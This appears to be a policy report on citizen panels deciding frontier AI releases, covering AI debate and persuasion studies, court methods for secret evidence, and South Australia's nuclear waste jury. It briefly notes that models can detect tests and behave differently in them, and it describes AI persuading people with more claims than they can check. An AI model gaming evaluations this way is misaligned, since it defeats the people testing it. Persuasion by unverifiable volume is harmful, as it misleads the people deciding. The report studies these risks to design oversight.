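In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then all at OpenAI, proposed using debates between AI systems to help people supervise models that know more than they do. They hoped that lying would be harder than exposing a lie, so the honest side would have an advantage even if the judge knew much less than the debaters.

Early experiments with AI debaters suggest that hearing opposing cases can help less informed judges in a narrow setting. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues gave two AI models a story and had them argue for different answers to a question about it. Judges couldn't read the story but could see quotations from it that software had verified. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without a debate. Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested more kinds of questions that year, with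 weaker models as judges. The judges answered correctly more often after a debate than after hearing a single adviser assigned to a random side. But debates were clearly better than letting the judge answer alone only when the debaters had information that the judge lacked.

Later experiments used more controversial topics. *AI Debate Aids Assessment* (2025) asked people with mainstream or sceptical beliefs about COVID-19 and climate change to judge factual claims. A debate between two AI advisers helped them more than a single adviser that argued for the right answer half the time, though sceptics gained less. A citizen panel on AI would also include people who already hold strong beliefs.

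*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own* (2025) used questions with no agreed answer. The researchers recorded each model's answer before having it debate. Models were more persuasive when defending the answer they had given, which fits the hope that lying is harder than arguing honestly. But when debaters took turns, the second speaker had an advantage, so organisers should vary who speaks last.

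The 2024 debates worked mainly because the text contained a right answer and judges could trust the quotations from it. A panel on catastrophic risk would have no such text to rely on. Nobody can look up the chance that a model will help cause a catastrophe, so a skilled debater may win without being right.

### When the advocate is more persuasive than any human

AI systems are already good enough to prepare the opposing cases. Roush, Gonier and colleagues (2025) built software that can take either side in a full competitive policy debate. In *A superpersuasive autonomous policy debating system*, they report that expert coaches preferred its arguments and evidence to those prepared by people.

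In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested how far AI systems can change ordinary people's minds. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human persuader, and rated it again. The strongest human group consisted of 56 competitive debaters, including four world champions. They helped choose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and could win up to £1,000. The debaters shifted opinion by 8.3 points, and the AI shifted it by 4.6 points more. After 43 of the debaters had trained with the AI that had beaten them, it still led by 4.1 points.

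In another experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional fundraisers raised donations by 6.6 pence per person, and the AI raised them by 21.3 pence.

The AI's advantage came mostly from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human length and speed, its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it was no more persuasive than the trained debaters. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. People were largely unable to tell which claims were false, and the share of false claims had almost no relation to whether they thought their partner had made things up.

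An AI advocate's advantage over a human one could easily decide a close vote. Among participants who at first opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human. Suppose 40 members of a 100-person panel favour a release and 60 oppose it. If opponents changed their minds at the same rates and no supporters switched, a human arguing for release would end up with 54 to 60 votes, short of a two-thirds majority, while an AI would end up with about 69, enough for one.

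A real hearing should reduce the effect, because panel members would discuss what they heard and, unlike in the experiment, an opponent would answer the persuader. The AI's effect also faded from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people whom the researchers contacted again after five to ten months. But a panel that votes on the last day of its hearing would vote long before that. Holding a second vote a few weeks later would let some of the persuasion wear off, though it would delay the release.

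Giving both sides the same AI system removes one unfairness, but it could let each side produce hundreds of claims, more than any panel member could check. The system's suppliers might also gain influence by deciding which positions it will defend, a risk Hackenburg and colleagues warn about.

A better rule is to let advocates use AI for research but have people present the case aloud, with each side limited to the same number of factual claims. If the limit is 12 per side, staff can check all 24 before the hearing. Written submissions need limits too, or advocates would move the extra claims into the briefing papers.

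### Choosing advocates and giving them access

If the company picks both advocates, it can choose a weak opponent, and organisers who pick both can do the same to whichever side they dislike. It would be safer for the company to choose the advocate for release and for organisations critical of the release to nominate the opposing advocate, who would be paid with public money. Both advocates should have the same budget and disclose past payments from AI companies. Panel members should also be able to call some witnesses, as a jury in South Australia did in 2016.

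Two advocates may not be enough to cover the range of expert views. Some specialists think extinction is a serious possibility, some think it is very unlikely, and others, such as Heidy Khlaaf, think nobody should put a number on it. If members hear only the first two positions, they may wrongly assume that the truth lies between them. Equal time can also make a fringe view look as common as a mainstream one. A survey of relevant experts that shows the full range of answers would help members see how many hold each view.

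The advocate against release needs the same version of the model as the company's advocate, the same test records, and enough computing power to run new tests. Otherwise, the company can answer every criticism by saying that the critic hasn't seen the model. Access also has to last long enough to be useful. NPR reports that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. Evidence too dangerous or secret to show panel members needs separate arrangements.

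### A neutral tester and written findings

Before testing begins, both advocates should agree on a few tests and say which results would count against their own case. The forecasters' exercise suggests that this won't bring the two sides together, but it does stop them from dismissing a bad result afterwards. A tester whom neither side pays should then run the tests.

An independent tester may be hard to find while evaluators depend on AI companies for access. Public funding and a legal right of access would help. Even an independent tester can't guarantee that the results are accurate, because models can increasingly detect tests and may behave differently in them. The tester should therefore explain to the panel what each test could have missed.

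After the hearing, the panel should publish its findings in the task force's three groups: facts both sides accept, disputed claims with the panel's view of each, and questions nobody can answer. For each unanswered question, the panel should state what it assumed and why. A finding might read, "We don't know whether the safeguards would stop a skilled attacker, so we assumed they would fail." Readers could then distinguish the evidence from the panel's caution, and a later panel could change the assumption if better evidence appeared.

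### Signs that the hearing has failed

The most likely failure is that members defer to the experts they find most impressive. They may have good reason to trust a particular expert, so agreeing with that expert doesn't prove they deferred in this way. But if members can't explain in their own words why they believed one side or what the strongest argument against it was, they probably did. Organisers could check this in private interviews before the vote. The forecasters could summarise their opponents' arguments well, so this is a reasonable standard to aim for.

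Deference to a neutral tester is harder to notice because everyone expects the panel to trust the tester. One sign would be panel findings that repeat the tester's report almost word for word, including its judgements about how much risk is acceptable, which the tester should have no say in.

If two panels hear the same case, organisers could swap the order of the speakers for one, or have different people present the arguments. A large difference between the votes would suggest members were responding to the performance. Organisers should also compare members' opinions before the hearing, just after it and a few weeks later. If opinions jump and then return most of the way, the advocates probably persuaded members without informing them.

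A panel that lists no unanswered questions about a new frontier model has almost certainly missed some. Panels also fail if they reject every disputed claim as unproven, because general distrust of experts is no better than deference to them.

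## Secret evidence before lay deciders

Opposing advocates can argue freely only about evidence that everyone in the room is allowed to see. Some evidence about a frontier model would be closed to the public or to one side because it is classified, commercially secret or dangerous to spread. A panel that ignores closed evidence may approve a dangerous model, but outsiders can't tell whether a decision that relies on it was reasonable. Courts have dealt with this problem for decades, often with jurors who have no security clearance.

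### What a panel would need to know

| Closed material | Example | What a yes or no decision requires |
|---|---|---|
| Classified threat assessments | An intelligence report on groups seeking biological weapons | Roughly how many groups there are, how capable they are, and how sure the analysts are |
| Trade secrets | A model's weights, training methods and source code | Whether the safeguards work, and whether testers had the version that the company will release |
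| Hazardous test results | A prompt that defeats the safeguards, or a method for making a virus | How often and how easily testers succeeded, and how much harm could follow |

The panel mostly needs conclusions and reasons to believe them. In the earlier example of biological attacks, the capability threshold depended on the number of groups, not their names. Or suppose that 12 of 20 novices completed a dangerous laboratory step with a model's help and 3 of 20 completed it without. A panel can weigh that result without reading the instructions the novices followed.

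Summaries of secret evidence work badly when experts disagree about the details. If the company's expert thinks the model's instructions would fail in a real laboratory and the opposing expert thinks they would work, someone independent has to read the instructions. Summaries also work badly when the secret is a single fact, for example that a particular terrorist group is waiting for this model. Officials could hardly describe that fact vaguely enough to protect their source and still let the panel judge how reliable the source was.

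### Classified evidence in American jury trials

American defendants who knew state secrets could once threaten to reveal them at trial, hoping that prosecutors would drop the charges. This tactic became known as greymail. Congress responded with the *Classified Information Procedures Act* (1980), which has judges deal with the secrets before the trial begins:

1. The defendant gives the court and the prosecutors written notice of any classified information that the defence expects to reveal.
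2. The judge decides which of it is relevant and admissible, giving written reasons for each item. The hearing is closed if the Attorney General certifies that an open one could expose secrets.
3. The government may ask to replace an admissible secret with a summary, or with a statement admitting the facts that the secret would tend to prove. The judge must agree if the defendant keeps "substantially the same ability" to make a defence.
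4. If the judge rejects the substitute and the government still won't disclose the secret, the judge normally dismisses the charges. A judge can also take a milder step, such as ruling against the government on the point in question.

A judge can't overrule a decision to classify information, but the government bears any disadvantage that comes from keeping it secret. *Keeping Government Secrets* (Reagan, 2013), a guide for federal judges, describes how this worked in a prosecution over funding for Hamas, where the defendant claimed that Israeli officers had tortured him into confessing. The government admitted that the officers had been authorised to use hoods, handcuffs and shackles, so the jury learned this without seeing the classified evidence. The defence could still question the officers about how they had treated him.

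Jurors sometimes see classified evidence. Court staff need a security clearance to handle it, but the Chief Justice's security rules, printed with the Act in the US Code, require no clearance or investigation of jurors. The judge may tell jurors not to repeat what they learn. But the defendant must be able to see whatever the jury sees. In 2008 an appeals court held that a trial judge was wrong to show jurors a small amount of classified information while keeping it from the defendant, Reagan reports. Judges have also doubted whether juries can handle large amounts of classified material. In 1977 another appeals court held that a contract dispute between two defence companies was unsuitable for a jury because so much of the evidence was classified.

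### The silent witness

Prosecutors have sometimes tried to show secrets to a jury in open court. In the "silent witness" method, the judge, jurors, lawyers and witness each have a copy of the same classified document. The witness refers to passages by page and line without reading them aloud, so the public can't follow.

In *United States of America v. Steven J. Rosen and Keith Weissman*, prosecutors accused two former lobbyists for a pro-Israel group of obtaining and passing on defence secrets, and wanted to use this method for almost all the classified evidence. Witnesses would have used codes such as "Country A", whose meanings would have changed during the trial, so Monaco might be Country A for one alleged disclosure and Country B for another. Jurors would have heard secret recordings through headphones while the public heard static.

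The judge, T. S. Ellis, rejected the plan in April 2007. The defendants wanted to show that newspapers had already published much the same information, and their lawyers couldn't make a detailed comparison in code. Ellis also thought the changing codes would confuse the jury. He doubted that the information needed such strict protection when the government was willing to show it to jurors who had no security clearance.

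His objection to the planned jury instruction matters most for AI. The jury had to decide whether the information was a closely held secret, and an order never to reveal it would suggest that it was. A panel could similarly infer that a model is dangerous if officials said its test results were too dangerous to publish. To reduce this effect, organisers could decide before testing which kinds of result to keep secret, and apply the same rule to reassuring and alarming results.

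In November Ellis approved a much narrower use of the method. The government had to show an overriding reason for secrecy, keep the closure as small as possible, prove that no reasonable alternative existed, and leave the defence about as strong as it would be in an open trial. Prosecutors had asked to use the method for 36 documents and 18 minutes 24 seconds of recordings. Ellis allowed 4 minutes 6 seconds of recordings and apparently none of the documents (Aftergood 2007, *AIPAC Court Adopts Silent Witness Rule*). Prosecutors dropped the case in 2009, before the compromise could be tested on a jury.

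### Partly secret trials in Britain

British courts have gone further in closing a trial to the public. Prosecutors accused Erol Incedal of plotting with a terrorist in Syria, either to target individuals such as Tony Blair or to carry out a mass shooting. A judge first ordered the whole trial held in secret and banned reporting of Incedal's name. In June 2014 the Court of Appeal, in *Guardian News and Media Ltd v AB and CD*, allowed the press to name him and opened a few parts of the trial, including the charges, some of the prosecution's opening speech and the verdict. It kept the core of the trial closed because there was a "serious possibility" that an open trial would deter the government from prosecuting.

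According to McNamara (2016), in *The implications of Incedal*, the court also let ten journalists attend some closed sessions and take notes, which they had to leave at the court. The court excluded even these journalists from other sessions. Reporters heard only about 10 of nearly 70 hours of evidence, by one estimate reported in The Global Legal Post's *Court of Appeal upholds reporting restrictions for Erol Incedal trial*.

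A jury acquitted Incedal of the plot at a retrial in 2015, though he received 42 months in prison for possessing a bomb-making manual. In February 2016 the Court of Appeal refused to lift the reporting restrictions, as Inforrm's *Court of Appeal dismisses media's terror trial secrecy appeal* (2016) reports. The press can therefore report the acquittal but not the reasons for it. If an AI panel approved a model after a hearing like this, people at risk would know the verdict but could not judge it.

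Incedal's acquittal suggests that lay people can hear secret evidence without simply deferring to the government. He could challenge that evidence because the secret hearings were closed to the public but not to him.

In Britain, the Crown Prosecution Service's *Jury Vetting* limits checks on jurors beyond criminal records to terrorism cases and to national security cases in which the court will probably hear evidence in secret. If a check reveals a problem, the prosecution can remove the juror with the Attorney General's personal approval. The Attorney General's Office's *Jury vetting right of stand by guidelines* permits departures from random selection only where they are essential. Hansard (1986) records a minister telling Parliament that a juror might misuse secret evidence "either voluntarily or under pressure". An AI panel would face the same danger, but the government that checked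 its members might also want a particular decision. An independent judge should therefore approve each removal, and the panel should publish the number of removals.

### When one side can't see the evidence

Britain's closed civil proceedings exclude one of the parties as well as the public. The Court of Appeal's full judgment in *Guardian News and Media Ltd & Ors v E Incedal* (2014) distinguishes this from a secret trial, which departs from open justice. Excluding a party raises concerns about natural justice, because people can't answer a case they don't know.

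Suppose someone sues the government for its part in their mistreatment abroad, and the defence depends on intelligence files. Since 2013, a judge sitting without a jury has been able to hear that evidence without the claimant or the claimant's lawyers present. A special advocate, a lawyer with security clearance, acts for the claimant in the hearing by arguing for more disclosure and challenging whatever remains secret. But after reading the secret material, the advocate generally can't discuss it with the claimant, who might have known that a date was wrong or a witness was lying.

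Judges have tried to limit this unfairness by requiring a gist, a summary of the main allegations. In 2009 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled on terrorism suspects whom the government had placed under strict restrictions without a trial. It held that suspects must be told enough about the allegations to instruct their special advocates effectively, even if that reveals secrets. But a gist isn't required in every case. In 2011 the Supreme Court decided that an immigration officer who was suing for discrimination had no automatic right to one, and under the 2013 law a judge only has to consider ordering a summary.

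A special advocate also can't expose every lie. In a dispute with the BBC over a report about a man known as X, MI5, the domestic intelligence service, told judges that it had neither confirmed nor denied that X was an informant. When the special advocates made enquiries, MI5 repeated this and added more detail. In fact, MI5 had authorised its head of communications to tell a BBC journalist in 2020 that X was an informant. The government later admitted that MI5's evidence was false and had misled the court and the special advocates. The journalist knew what MI5 had told him, but the special advocates had no independent way to find out. Without direct access to the model, an advocate before an AI panel would be in the same position.

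### Trade secrets and source code

Courts usually find trade secrets easier to handle than state secrets, because a leak mainly costs a company money. In American lawsuits between competitors, the judge issues a protective order that limits who may see each document. The order's strictest category often excludes the rival's employees, so only its outside lawyers and independent experts can read the material. The owner gets the experts' names in advance and can object to anyone with ties to a competitor.

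Source code often gets extra protection. Under the model order that federal courts in northern California use, the owner puts the code on a secured computer in a locked room with no internet connection. The other side's experts read it there and may print only limited portions. At trial, the lawyers show jurors the few passages that matter, and the judge can briefly close the courtroom to the public. At the 2018 trial over whether Uber had stolen technology from Waymo, a self-driving car company, the judge sent the public out during some technical testimony while the jury stayed. The companies settled before a verdict.

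These methods would work for most of a developer's secrets. Evaluators could examine the model on the company's premises and report whether the safeguards worked, without the panel seeing any code. But a model's weights are a trade secret that could also be dangerous. If criminals copied a dangerous model, compensating the company for its lost advantage wouldn't recover the model.

### The bird flu papers

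Scientists faced a similar problem in 2011 with research on H5N1, a bird flu virus that had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections but rarely spread between humans. Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin had each made a version that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Fouchier sent his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*.

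The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a group of outside experts, to review both papers. Its members read the full manuscripts. In December 2011 the board recommended that the journals publish the main findings but leave out details that would let others repeat the experiments. The government would try to arrange access for scientists and health officials who needed the rest.

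In February 2012 the World Health Organization convened 22 people, including the two lead researchers, research funders and directors of flu laboratories. They favoured publishing the papers in full after a delay. The American board met again at the end of March to consider revised manuscripts, and this time voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's. Both papers appeared within three months.

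The board had changed its mind for several reasons. It concluded that the revised papers wouldn't immediately enable anyone to cause harm, and it heard new evidence that knowing the mutations could help health officials spot dangerous strains in birds. In his revision, Fouchier also corrected a widespread impression that his airborne virus killed ferrets. The animals infected through the air had survived. Officials had also found no practical way to share the details with only some people, partly because of export controls and freedom of information law.

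The misunderstanding about the ferrets shows how a partial account can make research look more dangerous than it is, when few outsiders can correct it. Controlling who speaks to the reviewers can also distort their judgement. Michael Osterholm, a board member who opposed publishing Fouchier's paper, complained that officials had designed the March meeting to produce its result. The public could at least see from the 12–6 vote that well-informed people disagreed. A panel that uses closed evidence should likewise publish its vote and any dissent, removing only the secret details.

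### Designs for an AI panel

A good design would let panel members check what companies and officials tell them, and let the public check the panel. These aims conflict whenever members see evidence that the public does not.

**Summaries agreed by both sides.** The advocates for and against release could read the closed evidence and together write a summary for the panel and the public. If they disagreed, a judge would decide whether the panel could reach as good a decision from the summary as from the full evidence, much as American judges decide whether a summary would let a defendant mount an equally good defence. The public could check the panel's reasoning because it would have the same information. Panel members couldn't compare the summary with the original evidence, but they would have good reason to trust it if both sides had accepted it.

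If a company refused to allow an adequate summary, the panel could assume the worst on that point. This rule wouldn't work for secret government evidence against a release. If officials claimed that an intelligence report proved a model dangerous but wouldn't summarise it, the panel might be reckless to ignore them, but obeying them would give them a veto. A short suspension that only the legislature could extend would be a reasonable compromise.

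A sub-panel with security clearance, say seven of 100 members, could see all the evidence and tell the others whether their summary of it was fair. The other 93 and the public would have to trust them. Full clearance can take months and may exclude people with foreign relatives or large debts, which would make the sub-panel less representative. Ellis doubted that the US Constitution allowed a court to exclude jurors for failing a clearance investigation.

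Showing the evidence to all 100 members would avoid this division but make a leak more likely. If each person independently had a 1% chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak would be 7% for seven people, 11% for a jury of 12 and 63% for a panel of 100. That risk might be tolerable for a jailbreak that the company could soon fix, but not for instructions to make a virus.

Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee is a possible model for a cleared sub-panel, although its members are parliamentarians. The *Justice and Security Act 2013* lets it oversee the spending, policies and operations of the intelligence agencies. The prime minister can remove sensitive passages from its reports, but the committee must disclose that material has been removed. A cleared sub-panel should have the same duty. It should report only on facts, because the sub-panel's seven members would be too few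 to represent the public's view of acceptable risk.

**A cleared advocate for disclosure** would be a lawyer who sees all the closed evidence and asks a judge to open as much of it as possible. The advocate would help both the panel and the public by challenging excessive secrecy, but couldn't prove to either that the evidence kept secret was sound. The MI5 case suggests adding both a technical team that can run its own tests on the model and penalties for a company or agency that misleads the advocate. Unlike a special advocate, this lawyer should be able to send written questions to outside experts after seeing the evidence, with a judge checking that the questions reveal nothing dangerous.

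**Thresholds debated in public.** A panel could avoid most secret evidence by setting only a standing threshold and leaving experts to apply it. Members and the public would have the same information, so this design does best on both demands. But the experts would still rely on secret evidence, so neither the panel nor the public could check their decisions. The American review of frontier models already leaves such decisions to officials, under an unpublished framework. De Mooy proposes that the government publish yearly figures on how many models it reviewed, how long each review took and what it decided. Reviewers who failed to report would have to notify an inspector general or Congress. These measures would reveal long delays or a suspiciously high approval rate, but not whether any particular decision was right.

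A sensible arrangement would set thresholds in public and give the panel agreed summaries of the secret evidence in doubtful cases. A cleared advocate with access to the model would check each summary and argue for fuller disclosure. The sub-panel would meet only when the two sides couldn't agree on a summary, or when the advocate warned that a summary left out something that could change the verdict. If the panel still couldn't tell whether the model met its limit, it should refuse the release or allow only a restricted one, and publish the question that secrecy had left unanswered.

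## South Australia's 2016 citizens' jury on nuclear waste

In 2016 the government of South Australia asked about 350 people, chosen by lot, whether their state should store other countries' nuclear waste. About two-thirds said no, and the government abandoned the plan within a year. Most of the evidence was public, so the jurors had fewer problems with secrecy than a panel on AI would. But they still had to judge disputed forecasts about a project that would outlast both them and the government proposing it.

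### The case for taking the waste

South Australia mines uranium but has no nuclear power stations. In 2015 its government set up a royal commission, a formal public inquiry, to examine whether the state should do more in the nuclear industry. The Nuclear Fuel Cycle Royal Commission (2016) heard 132 expert witnesses and reported in May. It found that nuclear power wouldn't be profitable in the state under current market rules, but that burying other countries' used reactor fuel could be extremely profitable. The fuel has to stay isolated for at least 100,000 years, and the commission concluded that South Australia could store it safely.

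The plan was to take 138,000 tonnes of used fuel and 390,000 cubic metres of intermediate-level waste, for total revenue of more than A$257 billion, according to World Nuclear News' *Waste disposal offers opportunity to South Australia*. The commission expected income to exceed costs by more than A$100 billion over 120 years. The surplus came to A$51 billion, or about A$30,000 for each of the state's 1.7 million residents, when discounted at 4% a year because money received later is worth less.

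Nobody could check these figures against experience, because there was no market in the permanent disposal of foreign fuel. The Conversation's *Why would the world accept Australia’s offer to store nuclear waste* reports that the commission assumed a price of A$1.75 million per tonne. At that price, 138,000 tonnes would bring in about A$242 billion, so nearly all the revenue depended on one assumed price. The article adds that if Australia could offer an attractive price, countries with more experience of nuclear waste could too.

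The discount rate also made a large difference to the estimated profits. An appendix to the commission's report valued them at only A$11.5 billion at a commercial rate of 10%, as InDaily's *How a high-level nuclear waste dump could lose money* (2016) points out. A dollar received in 30 years is worth about 31 cents today at 4%, but only 6 cents at 10%.

The commission also said the project would need broad public support across the state, the consent of whichever community hosted it, and the backing of both main political parties. It wanted an independent board to oversee the public discussion, with no "arbitrary timeframe", although it thought opinion might become clear after 6 to 18 months. Parliament had already loosened a state law from 2000 that barred the government from spending public money to encourage such a project, so that the government could pay for consultation. The law's bans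 on importing nuclear waste and building a store for it stayed in force.

### Two juries in six months

The state's Labor premier, Jay Weatherill, advocated deliberative democracy. His government paid for the process, the nonprofit newDemocracy Foundation designed it, and the company democracyCo ran the sessions. The foundation's *Nuclear Fuel Cycle Engagement* describes the result as a "gateway decision" on whether the state had broad social consent to continue.

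*Learnings from South Australia's Nuclear Fuel Cycle Jury* (Carson, 2017) gives the organisers' account. Lyn Carson was newDemocracy's research director, so her admissions of failure are more credible than her praise. She reports that the government allowed six months for a process that ideally needed two years. South Australia was losing jobs, and ministers thought voters would resent a two-year discussion of a project that might create some.

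The organisers invited people at random and matched participants to the state's demographic profile, but not to its opinions on nuclear waste. World Nuclear News' *Facts alone do not convince South Australians* objects that the second jury was weighted towards people who had opted in. Nearly every citizen panel is weighted this way. Carson estimates that about 5% of jurors held strong views, roughly the share she would expect in the wider community.

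The first jury, of 52 people, met in July. It read the commission's report and picked the issues for the whole state to discuss. Officials then held more than 200 public sessions around the state. The second jury included some members of the first and met for six days over three weekends in October and November. Most news reports give it 350 members, but Carson counts 328.

Jurors chose some of the witnesses themselves. World Nuclear News' *Citizens' Jury says no to South Australian waste disposal* reports more than 100 witnesses in total. They included specialists in economics, safety and the environment, as well as Aboriginal representatives. Market researchers who had surveyed the state also attended and let jurors explore their data.

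Jurors wanted to know what the government planned to build, which was a stadium-sized concrete bunker several hundred metres underground. But speakers on the first day of evidence mostly explained how the royal commission had worked, because activists had attacked its integrity. Carson thinks this left jurors less informed when they questioned later witnesses.

Only four of the 328 jurors were Indigenous, by Carson's estimate. Even a perfectly proportional jury would have had only six or seven, since Aboriginal people make up about 2% of the state's population. The jury therefore had to learn what traditional owners wanted mainly from witnesses. (Traditional owners are Aboriginal people with ancestral rights and duties to a particular area of land.)

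The jurors did most of the drafting on the fourth day. In groups of seven, they spent an hour sharing what they had learned, then moved to new tables and did it again. Small groups wrote down the best arguments for and against the plan. The jurors sorted these into themes, and each group wrote a page on one theme for the whole jury. Carson says this worked very well, but the fifth day ran late and cut into the time for writing. She concedes that the final report was below the usual standard.

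### The verdict

On 6 November the jury gave Weatherill a 50-page report. The jury had been asked under what circumstances, "if any", the state could pursue the opportunity to store and dispose of foreign waste. About two-thirds of jurors answered that it should not do so under any circumstances. SBS's *Jury knocks back SA nuclear dump proposal* puts the share at 70%.

Jurors doubted the safety of the plan, but many of their objections would have applied even if the engineering were sound. They thought the promised billions were based on "assumptions with little support", and they did not trust the government to build, run and regulate the site properly. That distrust was relevant to risk because a repository's safety depends on the institutions that run it, and the project was meant to last 120 years.

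The majority also gave great weight to the refusal of Aboriginal communities. In the 1950s and 1960s Britain had tested nuclear weapons on Aboriginal land in South Australia, with the Australian government's agreement, and left contamination behind. The jurors gave the objections of this small minority more weight than its numbers alone would carry. This fits the argument from consent, which gives special weight to the views of the people who would bear the risk.

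According to SBS, many jurors believed they had no right to make such a decision. Members of an AI panel could also reject its authority to accept a risk for other people. Organisers should record that objection separately, because better evidence about the risk would not resolve it.

### How the plan ended

Weatherill at first signalled that the debate wasn't over and that he had to consider all community views, according to The New Daily's *SA citizen’s jury vote against storing nuclear waste* (2016). The following week, Liberal opposition leader Steven Marshall declared the plan dead. The royal commission had made support from both parties a condition, so Marshall could block the project without winning a vote.

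Weatherill then proposed a referendum and promised a veto to the Aboriginal community at any chosen site. Mark Parnell, a Greens member of the upper house, replied that the government lacked the upper house votes even to hold one. It needed four more votes, from the Liberals or the smaller parties, according to linksunten's *Is South Australia's nuclear dumping plan dead?*, a critical article reposted on an activist website.

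The referendum had a democratic case because a jury isn't the electorate, and Cristina Lafont's objection to blind deference would favour letting everyone decide. But newDemocracy had called the jury's verdict a gateway decision, and proposing a referendum after the jury said no looked like an attempt to get a different answer. A government that wants a referendum to follow a panel should announce it before the panel votes.

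In 2017 Weatherill said the plan was dead and a Labor government would not pursue it. That October a joint committee of parliament published its conclusions. Five of its six members, from Labor, the Liberals and the Greens, opposed going any further. The chair, Dennis Hood of the Australian Conservatives, was the exception. His speech appears in the Parliament of South Australia's *Joint Committee on Findings of the Nuclear Fuel Cycle Royal Commission* (2017).

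### A weak plan or a flawed jury

Opponents of the plan thought the jury had recognised a bad deal. The Ecologist's *No way! South Australians reject international nuclear waste dump* describes the jury as part of a failed government attempt to manufacture support. The organisers said the result disproved claims that they had fixed it. Iain Walker, newDemocracy's executive director, told the Adelaide news site InDaily that people who had accused them of manufacturing consent should "eat their words".

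Other people blamed the process, including Haydon Manning, a political scientist who testified to the jury and had supported deliberative democracy for years. The experience made him question the government's use of it (Manning, 2016, *Inside the ‘chaos’ and ‘bias’ of the citizens’ jury*). An official advisory board was responsible for ensuring that the juries were fair. It was satisfied with the wider consultation but said that the second jury's unprecedented size had "proved problematic", according to InDaily's *REVEALED* (2016). The board also noted public criticism of how the economic witnesses were selected, and reported that some jurors felt pressure from others while a minority report was being written.

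Carson also describes pressure from other jurors. Some began to wear red dots on their name tags to show they would vote no, and she counted about 30 comments from jurors who found the group intimidating. She compares the dots to wearing a "guilty" badge on a criminal jury. Randomly chosen groups don't usually form blocs like this, but she suspects that a subject as divisive as nuclear waste will always attract some activists.

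The pressure alone probably didn't reverse the result. If 328 people voted and two-thirds said no, the count was about 219 to 109 against. At least 55 of those no voters would have had to favour the plan privately for opinion to be evenly split. Even if each of the 30 comments came from a different juror who voted no out of fear, the count without intimidation would still have been 189 to 139 against.

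Recruitment and one-sided evidence could have had larger effects. Hood cites a government survey in which 43% of South Australians supported a waste facility and 20% were undecided, which leaves 37% opposed. If the jurors had started with the same opinions and every undecided juror had turned against the plan, only 57% would have voted no. So either some supporters changed their minds, or the jury was more hostile than the public from the start. The survey respondents and the jurors also answered different questions. A secret vote on the jury's own question before the first hearing would have helped distinguish these explanations.

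Hood thinks the verdict shows only that jurors had too little information to say yes. An academic study of the effects of citizen panels, *Using Participedia to Study the Impact of Mini-Publics*, records a similar criticism, that neither the jury nor the public understood the issue well enough. It also suggests that the public may find a panel's recommendations more credible because its members are drawn at random.

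The government's publicity probably helped the no side. newDemocracy had advised officials to ask the public open questions rather than sell an outcome, but much of their material did the opposite. Jurors showed this material to the facilitators as proof that the government had already decided. Carson thinks the publicity made Weatherill's assurances to the jury hard to believe.

The criticisms of the process are serious, but the jury's main reasons still hold. The price per tonne was a guess, and Aboriginal communities had refused. Against the second point, Hood mentions that the head of the state's native title service, which helps Aboriginal people with land claims, had told the committee that majority support was possible, though that possibility didn't amount to consent.

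The verdict is therefore good evidence that the state shouldn't have gone ahead on the case before it, but weaker evidence that South Australians would never accept such a project. For example, signed contracts with foreign customers could have answered the economic doubts, and the royal commission had wanted officials to find out during the consultation whether customers would commit.

With hindsight, Carson would have held seven local juries of 40 to 50 people for three or four days each, then brought them together for two or three more. She would also have spaced the days about three weeks apart to leave time for reading. With separate juries, a faction in one room would have had less influence, and matching verdicts would have been more convincing than one large vote.

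### What carries over to AI releases

Members of an AI panel would probably judge the developer and the regulator as well as the model. They might accept a 1 in 100,000 chance of catastrophe but refuse a release because they doubt that the company will maintain its safeguards. A single yes-or-no vote would not show that reason. Organisers could first ask members whether they would accept the risk if the estimate were correct, and then whether they trust the people responsible for keeping it that low. If most members answered yes and then no, the regulator would know to fix oversight before reconsidering the risk limit.

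A government may also convene a panel hoping it will say yes. Weatherill's government could defend its jury as independent because the jury said no, but a yes after the same publicity would have been hard to defend. Neither the agency that wants a release nor officials who want to stop it should therefore have any part in writing a panel's briefing papers.

Weatherill's response also shows that a jury's no has little force if politicians can treat it as one opinion among many. But South Australian law already banned the waste, so the jury's no took effect if parliament did nothing. An AI panel would usually lack this advantage. If a purely advisory American panel refused a release and Congress did nothing, the company could go ahead. The panel's refusal would have the same force as the jury's only if a law forbade release until the panel approved it.

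Refusing the waste was also reversible, because the fuel would remain in temporary storage abroad and a later government could reopen the question with better evidence. A panel that refuses an AI model can reconsider too, but by then the model may be obsolete or a rival may have released something similar. Approving an open-weight model would be much harder to undo than approving a repository that would take many years to build.

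The waste would have gone to a particular place, so the jury could identify and hear from the traditional owners, who had the strongest claim to refuse it. A catastrophic AI risk has no host community, so every country could make the same claim, and a national panel would hear from only a few of those countries.

South Australia had no rival whose progress set a deadline. Its six-month limit was political, and the government could have taken the two years that Carson wanted without making the waste more dangerous. About 15 new leading AI models could appear in two years. South Australia's refusal also kept the waste out of the state whatever other countries did, but no single country can keep out a dangerous AI model by refusing it.

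## Nuclear waste repositories sited by local consent

South Australia's jury refused foreign waste on behalf of the whole state, before anyone had picked a site. Several other countries have asked the people who would live beside the waste, an approach called consent-based siting that has had some success. Finland licensed the world's first permanent repository for spent nuclear fuel in October 2026, 26 years after a local council agreed to host it. The United States spent about $15 billion on a site in Nevada that the state opposed, and has buried no waste there.

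The details vary by country, but the process usually has five steps:

1. A waste agency publishes what it needs from a site and invites communities to come forward.
2. Interested communities learn about the project, usually with money from the agency to hire their own advisers.
3. They negotiate benefits and conditions while geologists study the rock.
4. They may withdraw at any time until a stated point.
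5. The council or the residents vote on whether to host the repository. A regulator separately decides whether it is safe.

### Finland and Sweden

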